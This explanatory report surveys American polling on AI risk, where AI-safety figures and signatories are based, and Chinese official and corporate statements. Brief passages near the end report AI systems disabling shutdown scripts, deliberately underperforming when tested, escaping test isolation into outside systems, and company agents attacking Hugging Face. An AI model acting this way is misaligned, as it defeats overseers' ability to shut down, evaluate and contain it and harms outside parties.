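American opinion is far better documented than Chinese opinion, partly through exit polls from the November 2026 midterm elections. Majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast, and most Americans want people to stay in control of it. But data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems, seem to have mattered more in those elections than fear of extinction.

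### Two national polls from September 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slower pace. The margin of error is 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace.

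Respondents also rated how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times, most people also rated limiting environmental harm and economic growth this highly, while about half did so for promoting innovation and slightly under half for competing with China. People could rate every aim highly, so the poll doesn't show which ones they would give up. An earlier Fox News poll made voters choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, as Balara reported in *Fox News Poll* (2025).

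In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of American AI companies, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That 30% is the closest the poll comes to showing support for the halt advocates, but a stop that ends with a safety evaluation is milder than what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

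Most Americans also distrust the people who would have to carry out these remedies. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In January, a Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023.

### Party differences

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of adults in a July Pew survey agreed with neither party's AI policies. A Fox News poll in April put the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, but almost all respondents picked a party, and the gap was within the margin of error.

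In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. His overall ratings in Pew's July survey were almost the same, at 34% and 64%, so the AI ratings may simply reflect people's opinion of Trump.

The difference between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares the AP-NORC result with polls by Fox News, YouGov and Sacred Heart University. YouGov's September figures come from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) covers Sacred Heart's post-midterm survey of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey.

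| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | Prioritise protecting the public interest | 83% | 77% |
| Fox News, May | Coordinate AI regulation with other countries | About 60% | About 40% |
| YouGov, July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
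| WSHU, after the midterms | Concerned about misleading AI-generated political content | 69% | Over 75% |

The parties may have moved apart during 2026. In February, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) described Republicans and Democrats as holding largely the same views, based on Ipsos data. The party gap on whether AI was developing too fast was 12 points in July and 22 points in late September, after Trump had dismissed the call for a slowdown, and Republicans may have followed him. But YouGov and AP-NORC worded the question differently, and AP-NORC's party gap has a margin of error of about six points if each party's supporters made up a little under half its sample. Even in September, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

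Republicans and Democrats give similar priority to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats care more about environmental harm. So a Republican and a Democrat who both want AI slowed down may disagree about an agreement with Beijing, or about their reasons for opposing a new data centre.

### Age and education

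Polls differ on whether younger or older Americans are more worried. In the January Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI, and AP-NORC asked all adults about its development, which may explain some of the difference. Young people's opinions of AI may also have worsened between the two polls, as they did in Public First's yearly surveys.

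Young people can like using AI and still fear what it will do to their careers. RealClearPolling reports that younger Americans are more comfortable using it regularly and feel more excited than anxious about its prospects. But in a March Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and Generation Z (born from the late 1990s onwards) was the most pessimistic. Few young adults trust AI to make ethical decisions either. In YouGov's July poll, 22% of adults under 30 did, twice the national figure.

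Opinion also varies by education and sex. In the April Fox News poll, 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, about the same share as among Democrats (61%) and slightly lower than among independents (64%).

### Changes since 2021

Most of the increase in general concern happened in 2023, well before the warnings of 2026. When Pew first asked in 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure was 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in August 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives 52% for Pew's latest survey. Over the same five years, the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9%.

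Quinnipiac's question about daily life shows a later rise. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the figure was 53%, so the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation did not noticeably change it.

Both trends can be right. In Pew's latest survey, 37% chose the middle answer, and someone could give that answer every year while changing their mind about whether AI will do them more good than harm. Roser compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in all of them, so that result doesn't depend on one pollster's question.

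The share of poll respondents who said AI was moving too fast did not rise steadily in 2026. In January, about 60% of voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, and in May, 71% of Americans said this of its development in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov found 63% in July, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. This question could easily fail to measure growing alarm, because someone who already thought AI was moving too fast in May can't give a stronger answer in September. YouGov concluded in September that concerns were rising quickly.

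### The subjects that move votes

Jobs are the most widespread economic worry about AI. In Pew's July survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 44% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Tech Newsday reports that 64% in the May poll thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, which suggests how easily people can move between worrying about work and worrying about survival.

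There is less polling on children. Quinnipiac found in March that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education. Warnings about children also did well at making people want to act in message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, but that doesn't necessarily change how people vote.

Over half of voters also opposed companies building superintelligence, Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), a few days before the midterms. But very few people ranked AI as their top issue, as Jain's survey had found that spring. In the AP's poll of midterm voters, about four in ten chose the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

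Data centres are the AI issue most likely to have moved votes. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed local data centres in every state with a close Senate race.

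Data centres will look more important in an exit poll that asks about them by name than in one that asks voters to pick a single top issue. Voters can also call an issue a major factor in their vote even if they would have chosen the same candidate without it.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that campaign groups that spent heavily in support of AI struggled to win races. Climate Power, which campaigns on climate change, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in the most competitive contests (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). CBS also found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the issue helped them. If 52% of voters backed Democrats,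 and 85% of those voters and 66% of Republican voters opposed data centres, then 76% of all voters would be opponents and 58% of those opponents would have voted Democratic, even if the issue hadn't changed a single vote. Most Republicans did oppose a local data centre, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Politicians acted as if the issue mattered. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who attacked his change of position and promised a moratorium. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whose vote for tax breaks for data centre developers drew criticism during the campaign. Both Democrats won in a very good year for their party, so it is hard to say how much the data centre issue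 helped them.

The clearest evidence comes from direct votes on data centres, where the vast majority of measures to restrict them passed. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which takes a sceptical view, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. The measures also ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval, so their success doesn't show nationwide support for a ban.

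It also isn't clear how much of this opposition is about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, along with rising energy prices. In Pew's July survey, 54% of adults were very concerned about the price of electricity. Voters who oppose data centres because of electricity bills or noise may not object to more capable AI if companies build the data centres elsewhere.

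### The Bay Area, Harvard and New York

Carnegie California, part of a foreign-policy research institute, surveyed the state in the summer of 2025. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) describes residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the best-known voices in the AI debate work, as more hopeful about work than other Californians but more worried about particular faults in the technology.

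More than half of employed people in the Bay Area said AI had changed their career or was making them consider its effect on their job prospects. Elsewhere in California, majorities reported no effect on their careers or plans. Bay Area workers were also more likely to use AI every day and to say it made them more productive. Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but more concerned about bias, harmful content, false answers and poorer work. Klaus and Baldassare think greater use has made people more aware of these risks, though the survey can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in education or employer.

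On most questions about work, Los Angeles residents answered more like people in the Central Valley, a farming region, than like people in the Bay Area. Klaus and Baldassare point out that the Bay Area economy has benefited from investment in AI, while Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over its use. People across the state agreed much more about privacy, fraud and misinformation than about work, and majorities in all partisan groups supported protecting workers whom AI displaces. These questions are about ordinary harms, so the comparison doesn't show whether people near the AI companies are more afraid of humans losing control of AI.

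On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, then discussed the claim with a physicist who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares their answers with those from other surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

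| Group | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| American voters (1,001) | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates (273) | 2024 | About 40% |
| Event audience (89), before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| Event audience (89), after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

The undergraduates were much less likely to agree than the national sample, so the audience's answers can't represent a general Harvard view. Only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia. As with their probability estimates, self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the surveys also took place in different years.

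Politicians have taken up AI in several parts of the country. California has debated its own AI safety laws, New York held a hearing in October 2026, and data centres were an election issue in Texas and Ohio. The hearing is poor evidence of what local people think, because it shows what officials consider worth discussing and its witnesses may have come from anywhere. But together with the national polls, these events suggest that worry about AI extends beyond California. The detailed argument about extinction may still be confined to much smaller circles.

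### How worry spread, and what polls can't show

The World Risk Poll showed that many Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2019, before specialists' argument about extinction reached a mass audience. That happened in spring 2023, with the open letter and the one-sentence statement. In July, 70% of voters agreed with the statement when pollsters read them its wording, and in August Pew recorded the 14-point jump in concern.

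The order of events fits the idea that experts' warnings alarmed the public, but many people also tried ChatGPT for the first time during those months. They may have become uneasy because of what it could do or because of news about cheating and jobs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac also found that Americans were using AI more and liking it less.

The Harvard study shows that direct argument can change some minds. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe after the talk, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Across the whole audience, 61% did not change their answer. No comparison group heard a different talk, so the change may partly reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Newspaper readers who come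 across a warning between other stories might react much less.

Polls that question different people each time can also hide opposite changes in opinion that cancel out. Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm fell from 55% to 53% between March and September. That could happen if hardly anyone changed their mind, or if 12% of Americans became less pessimistic and 10% became more so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center can tell these cases apart because it interviewed the same 1,241 adults in early 2026 and again in June and July. Its second round ended on 19 July, too early to measure the effect of the September warnings. Even with a panel that continued into the autumn, it would be hard to identify the cause of a change in opinion, since people may follow news about AI risk because they were already becoming worried.

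## Where the people and organisations in the debate are based

The names on open letters, the institutions listed on research papers and the addresses of organisations show who takes part in the organised debate. American institutions are the largest group in most of these records. Many other participants are based in Britain, Canada and continental Europe, and a small group of Chinese scientists appears repeatedly.

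### What the four letters asked for

Four open letters provide the longest lists of names. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some counts come from Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) and Willison (2026).

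| Letter | What the signatories wanted | Number of signatories | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if companies refused | 31,810 | The public |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority | Over 350 at release | AI experts and public figures |
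| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | Over 700 at release, later 134,015 | The public |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | Employees of frontier AI companies |

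The totals are a poor measure of which demand was most popular, because the 134,015 people could come from anywhere, while the 1,324 had to work for one of a handful of companies.

Company leaders signed some of these letters but not others. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement, which did not commit them to any specific action. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), no leaders of their companies signed the superintelligence statement, although six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI did. Amodei and many other senior people then signed "Pacing the Frontier", which requests the means to slow down later but takes no position on whether anyone should.

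Some people signed even that with reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers having a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The lists of signatories are therefore better evidence of who takes part in the debate than of what each person believes.

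### Signatories by country

Neither of the 2023 letters includes a count of signatories by country, but most signatories gave an affiliation, so a sample can be classified. The table covers the first 100 names under the extinction statement and the first 200 entries in a copy of the pause letter's list, which the blog careersettler (2023) posted in *List of Signatories in the Letter*.

Each person counts towards the country where the first organisation in their entry has its headquarters, even if they no longer work there. Vincent Conitzer lists Carnegie Mellon University and then Oxford, so he counts towards the United States. Entries with no organisation, or with one that has no obvious home country, count as unclear. The head of Getty Images appears twice among the first 100 entries of the pause letter, so that column adds up to 99.

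| Country of first organisation | Pause letter, 1–100 | Pause letter, 101–200 | Extinction statement, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 22 | 61 |
| Britain | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Canada | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Rest of Europe | 21 | 47 | 6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Unclear | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The American share of the pause letter's signatories falls by about half between the first hundred names and the second. The list begins with celebrities and well-known scientists, such as Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak. After them come mostly professors, nearly half of them in continental Europe. A journalist who quoted only the top names would therefore make the letter look more American than the longer list does. The second hundred isn't a random sample of all 31,810 signatories either, since few members of the general public are professors.

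Classifying people by employer also hides who owns the employer and where the people were born. Nine of the 17 signatories of the extinction statement classified as British worked for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. Counting them by owner instead would raise the American total to 70 and cut the British total to eight. Mira Murati, born in Albania, and Max Tegmark, born in Sweden, count as American, while Hinton, born in London, counts as Canadian.

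Personal networks also affect who signs. In one run of 11 names under the extinction statement, nine belong to people at the University of Toronto. Colleagues presumably passed the statement around, and people at a university where nobody knew the organisers would have been less likely to hear of it. Language may also have affected who signed the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute offered in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese.

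A different organiser can reach people in different countries. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes people from AAAI-Nigeria, the Digital Agenda for Tanzania Initiative, AI Safety Asia and a federal university in southern Brazil. The call sought international agreement on things AI must never do, and this wording may also have appealed to people who would not have signed a letter about pausing. Still, these signatories are a reason not to interpret the absence of Africans or Latin Americans from the top of the other lists as a lack of interest.

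### Chinese signatories

None of the first 237 entries under the pause letter lists an institution in mainland China, and only one lists a university in Hong Kong. When the extinction statement came out two months later, TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as signatories. The list now also includes a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, researchers at the companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.

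The superintelligence statement also has Chinese supporters. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Future of Life Institute checked eight leading AI companies for signatories, and the only chief executive it found was Zhang Peng of the Chinese company z.AI. It found nobody at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta or Musk's xAI. Zhang Peng's signature shows that the head of a Chinese AI company can publicly support a ban that the leaders of the large American companies have avoided, though one executive can't speak for an industry.

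"Pacing the Frontier" seems to have no signatories from Chinese companies. Signing it means asking the American government to lead, which an employee of a Chinese company would probably find awkward.

The same few Chinese experts appear repeatedly at international meetings. Yao and Zhang signed a declaration in London with Bengio and Russell, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that had earlier produced statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. On 30 April 2026, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, spoke about existential risk at a public meeting that Senator Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua University, 2026).

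Perhaps only a few Chinese scientists care about AI risk. Or Western organisers may keep inviting people they already know, who speak English and are senior enough to talk to foreigners without trouble. The lists are consistent with either explanation, so they are better evidence that the concern exists in China than of how common it is there.

### Signatories inside the companies

The July 2026 letter gives the clearest view of employers, because only staff at frontier companies signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who searched the letter's website for company names and compared the results with LinkedIn staff numbers.

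| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Anthropic may attract people who are already worried, and its chief executive's signature may have made signing feel safe. The percentages are rough because a text search also picks up company names in comments, and the staff numbers include people in sales and other non-research jobs. Mowshowitz notes that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than the three companies' 4% average.

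Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), so almost a quarter of these signatories cannot be traced to a country.

The first 20 people listed on the website all worked for American companies or organisations attached to them. Many had moved to the United States from abroad. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation was born in Poland, Jan Leike of Anthropic in Germany, Mike Krieger of Anthropic in Brazil and Dawn Song of Meta in China. Another signatory of the request to Washington, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, identified himself as a foreign national and said that the freedom and prosperity of other countries depended on American support for the effort.

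A few signatories worked for companies elsewhere. SiliconANGLE mentions Inherent Laboratories in London, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* mentions the French company Mistral. Among US companies, Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

### Research papers

Open letters mostly list people who were asked to sign, while research papers show who does the work, although they have biases too. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington, counts AI safety papers by their authors' institutions. Its *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data up to the end of 2023, ranks American universities and companies first, followed by those of China, Britain, Germany and Canada.

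China's second place is higher than its place in any of the letters. But China publishes a very large amount of AI research of every kind, and its organisations are less prominent in safety than in other AI topics, as the group had found in *The state of global AI safety research*. American research puts more emphasis on safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide but 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 8,600 papers.

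Most of those 8,600 papers are probably not about extinction, because "AI safety" also covers work such as making a medical model reliable. A country could publish many papers of that kind and almost none on keeping control of a superintelligence.

Translation makes the Chinese count even less certain. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese paper about preventing dangerous behaviour in a model might appear in English under "security", and a paper on protecting data might appear under "safety". Such errors could move China's total in either direction. An English-language search would also tend to miss the Chinese work on recursive self-improvement that Qian describes. Papers by Chinese researchers at Stanford count as American, and papers by those at Oxford count as British.

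### How the community formed

The people who first worried about superintelligence belonged to a few groups in a small number of countries. They read each other's blogs and often shared funders. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later settled in the Bay Area. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The two circles met through *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Bostrom's institute sponsored. Yudkowsky wrote many of his early essays there before he started the forum LessWrong in 2009.

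London's part in the debate began with a company, DeepMind, which Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded there in 2010. Legg already took the danger of superintelligent machines seriously. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype who had read Yudkowsky, was an early investor. He went on to help start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and later invested in Anthropic.

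Oxford was also an early home of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that began there in 2011, advised graduates on how to do the most good and increasingly recommended work on AI risk. Many who took that advice ended up in California, where OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared beliefs and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine its online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

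Suppose a student reads about AI risk on a forum, gets career advice from people who take it seriously, wins a prize for an essay on the subject and then joins a safety team at an AI company. If she signs an open letter, her signature may not reflect an independent judgement, and her colleagues may have come by the same route. A thousand signatures from such a closely connected group are weaker evidence than a thousand from people who reached their opinion separately. This doesn't show that the community is wrong, since climate scientists also learn from and recruit one another.

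The way the movement grew also helps to explain where its members are based. It spread through English-language blogs, Oxford seminars and jobs in San Francisco, so it would have been much easier to join from Toronto or Melbourne than from Chengdu, whatever people in Chengdu thought about the danger of AI.

### Organisations, funders and companies

Many of the best-known safety organisations are still in the places where the community began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and METR are in Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from San Francisco. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which closed in 2024. Conjecture and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are in London. Newer groups elsewhere include SaferAI in France, AI Governance & Safety Canada, and Concordia AI in Beijing.

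There are fewer large donors, and American money matters most. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been the biggest philanthropic funder. It is based in San Francisco and mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has also funded work in Britain, including at Bostrom's institute. Addresses therefore understate American influence, because an Oxford researcher on a Californian grant is counted as British in every list. Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin are also major donors. Buterin, who was born in Russia and grew up in Canada, co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin all signed the extinction statement.

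AI companies are concentrated in fewer countries than the organisations that criticise them. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute checked for signatories, five are American or American-owned and three are Chinese. The letters are meant to change the behaviour of companies in those two countries, which is one reason campaigners elsewhere tend to address the American or Chinese government.

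### Government institutes

Governments began to build their own expertise in 2023. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* defines an AI safety institute as a state body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and exchanges information with others.

*The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that Britain was the first country to begin setting up an AI safety institute. In June 2023, about seven and a half months before the United States did the same, it appointed a leader for what became its institute, and it gave the institute £100 million. Japan and Singapore set up institutes in 2024. Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea joined an agreement to form an international network, but had announced few details of their plans when the report was written.

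Some of these bodies have since changed their purpose or at least their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some institutes now concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons or technical standards, so a list of them is a poor guide to how worried each government is about losing control of AI.

China isn't part of the network but has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who have all expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

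### Britain as a test case

Britain has played a large part in the debate. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* in Oxford, and three founders in London started one of the first companies to aim openly at general intelligence. Britain created the first government AI safety institute and ranks third in safety papers, with about a fifth of America's population. It supplied 17 of the first 100 signatories of the extinction statement. British participants helped define the problem before most American politicians had heard of it, so they can't have been merely repeating an American worry.

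Much of this British activity now depends on decisions made in the United States. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Californian donors have supported several British research groups. The British institute relies on companies in San Francisco for early access to the models it tests, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it in 2026. The debate about AI risk has been British as well as American from the start, but most of the companies that could act on it are American, and no frontier company of comparable size is British-owned.

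## What Chinese officials, companies and researchers say

Any slowdown of frontier AI would depend on Chinese companies as well as American ones. Chinese officials often mention loss of control, but as a danger that the state can manage. The heads of Chinese AI companies say little about it, while a few eminent scientists warn openly of extinction. Pollsters have hardly asked the public about it. These groups also differ in how freely they can speak, so a statement from one group is weak evidence of what the others think.

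### The party and the state

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response should keep AI "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI put that sentence first in its memo on Chinese willingness to cooperate. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found three days after the speech that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so Xi can't have been responding to that discovery.

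Safety was one of four points in Xi's speech, alongside growth, cultural diversity and global governance. He also objected to countries that define national security too broadly in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls.

Xi can raise the subject without risk. Once he has used a phrase, officials and researchers can safely repeat it, so some later mentions of loss of control may just be echoing him. But Chinese officials had voiced the idea before July. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Both quotations come from MIRI, which wants an international halt and so had reason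 to choose the most encouraging statements.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives a much more detailed official account. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people need to watch carefully whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what they can foresee and control.

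Amodei cites the same trend as a reason to slow down. TC260 instead puts promoting innovation first, while treating the prevention of safety risks as the starting point and goal of regulation. It also wants people to develop shared rules for catastrophic risks.

TC260 says that some models have reportedly rewritten or disabled a shutdown script when told to shut down, and carried on with their task. Others have reportedly recognized that they were being tested and deliberately done worse. Some have reportedly broken out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems, which sounds like the attack on Hugging Face, although the committee names no company. The same classification of risks includes export controls by "individual countries", which an American list would probably leave out, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

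Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. In a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick for regulators to judge companies by. He thinks companies that follow it will also gain their customers' trust.

TC260 published the framework on 14 September. The same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slower pace by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The state-run newspaper China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the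 guest list.

A day later Guo called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His two statements are consistent if Beijing accepts that AI could escape control but objects to American companies deciding how fast it develops. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, takes roughly this view in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and called AI a "core sovereignty capability". But a spokesman delivers an agreed line, so Guo's statements are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what officials privately believe.

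### Companies

At Huawei's annual conference on 17 September, rotating chairman Eric Xu said that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how far their models have come, and that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. In a much-quoted remark, he suggested that Chinese developers speed up until "they could also feel the risks", while keeping a balance between development and safety. An Oxford researcher agreed with his premise, according to Stan's *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026).

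Even if the premise is right, it is a poor argument for speeding up, because a company that moves faster has less time to prepare for the danger. Xu also has a commercial interest, because Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of the computing equipment developers need to train advanced models. He said the same day that Huawei couldn't make enough to meet demand.

There was already evidence that Chinese models could misbehave as American ones had. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by CNA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek warns in a recent paper, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", Mint reports. This suggests DeepSeek's staff know that agents can't be relied on to behave well, but it isn't evidence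 that they fear extinction.

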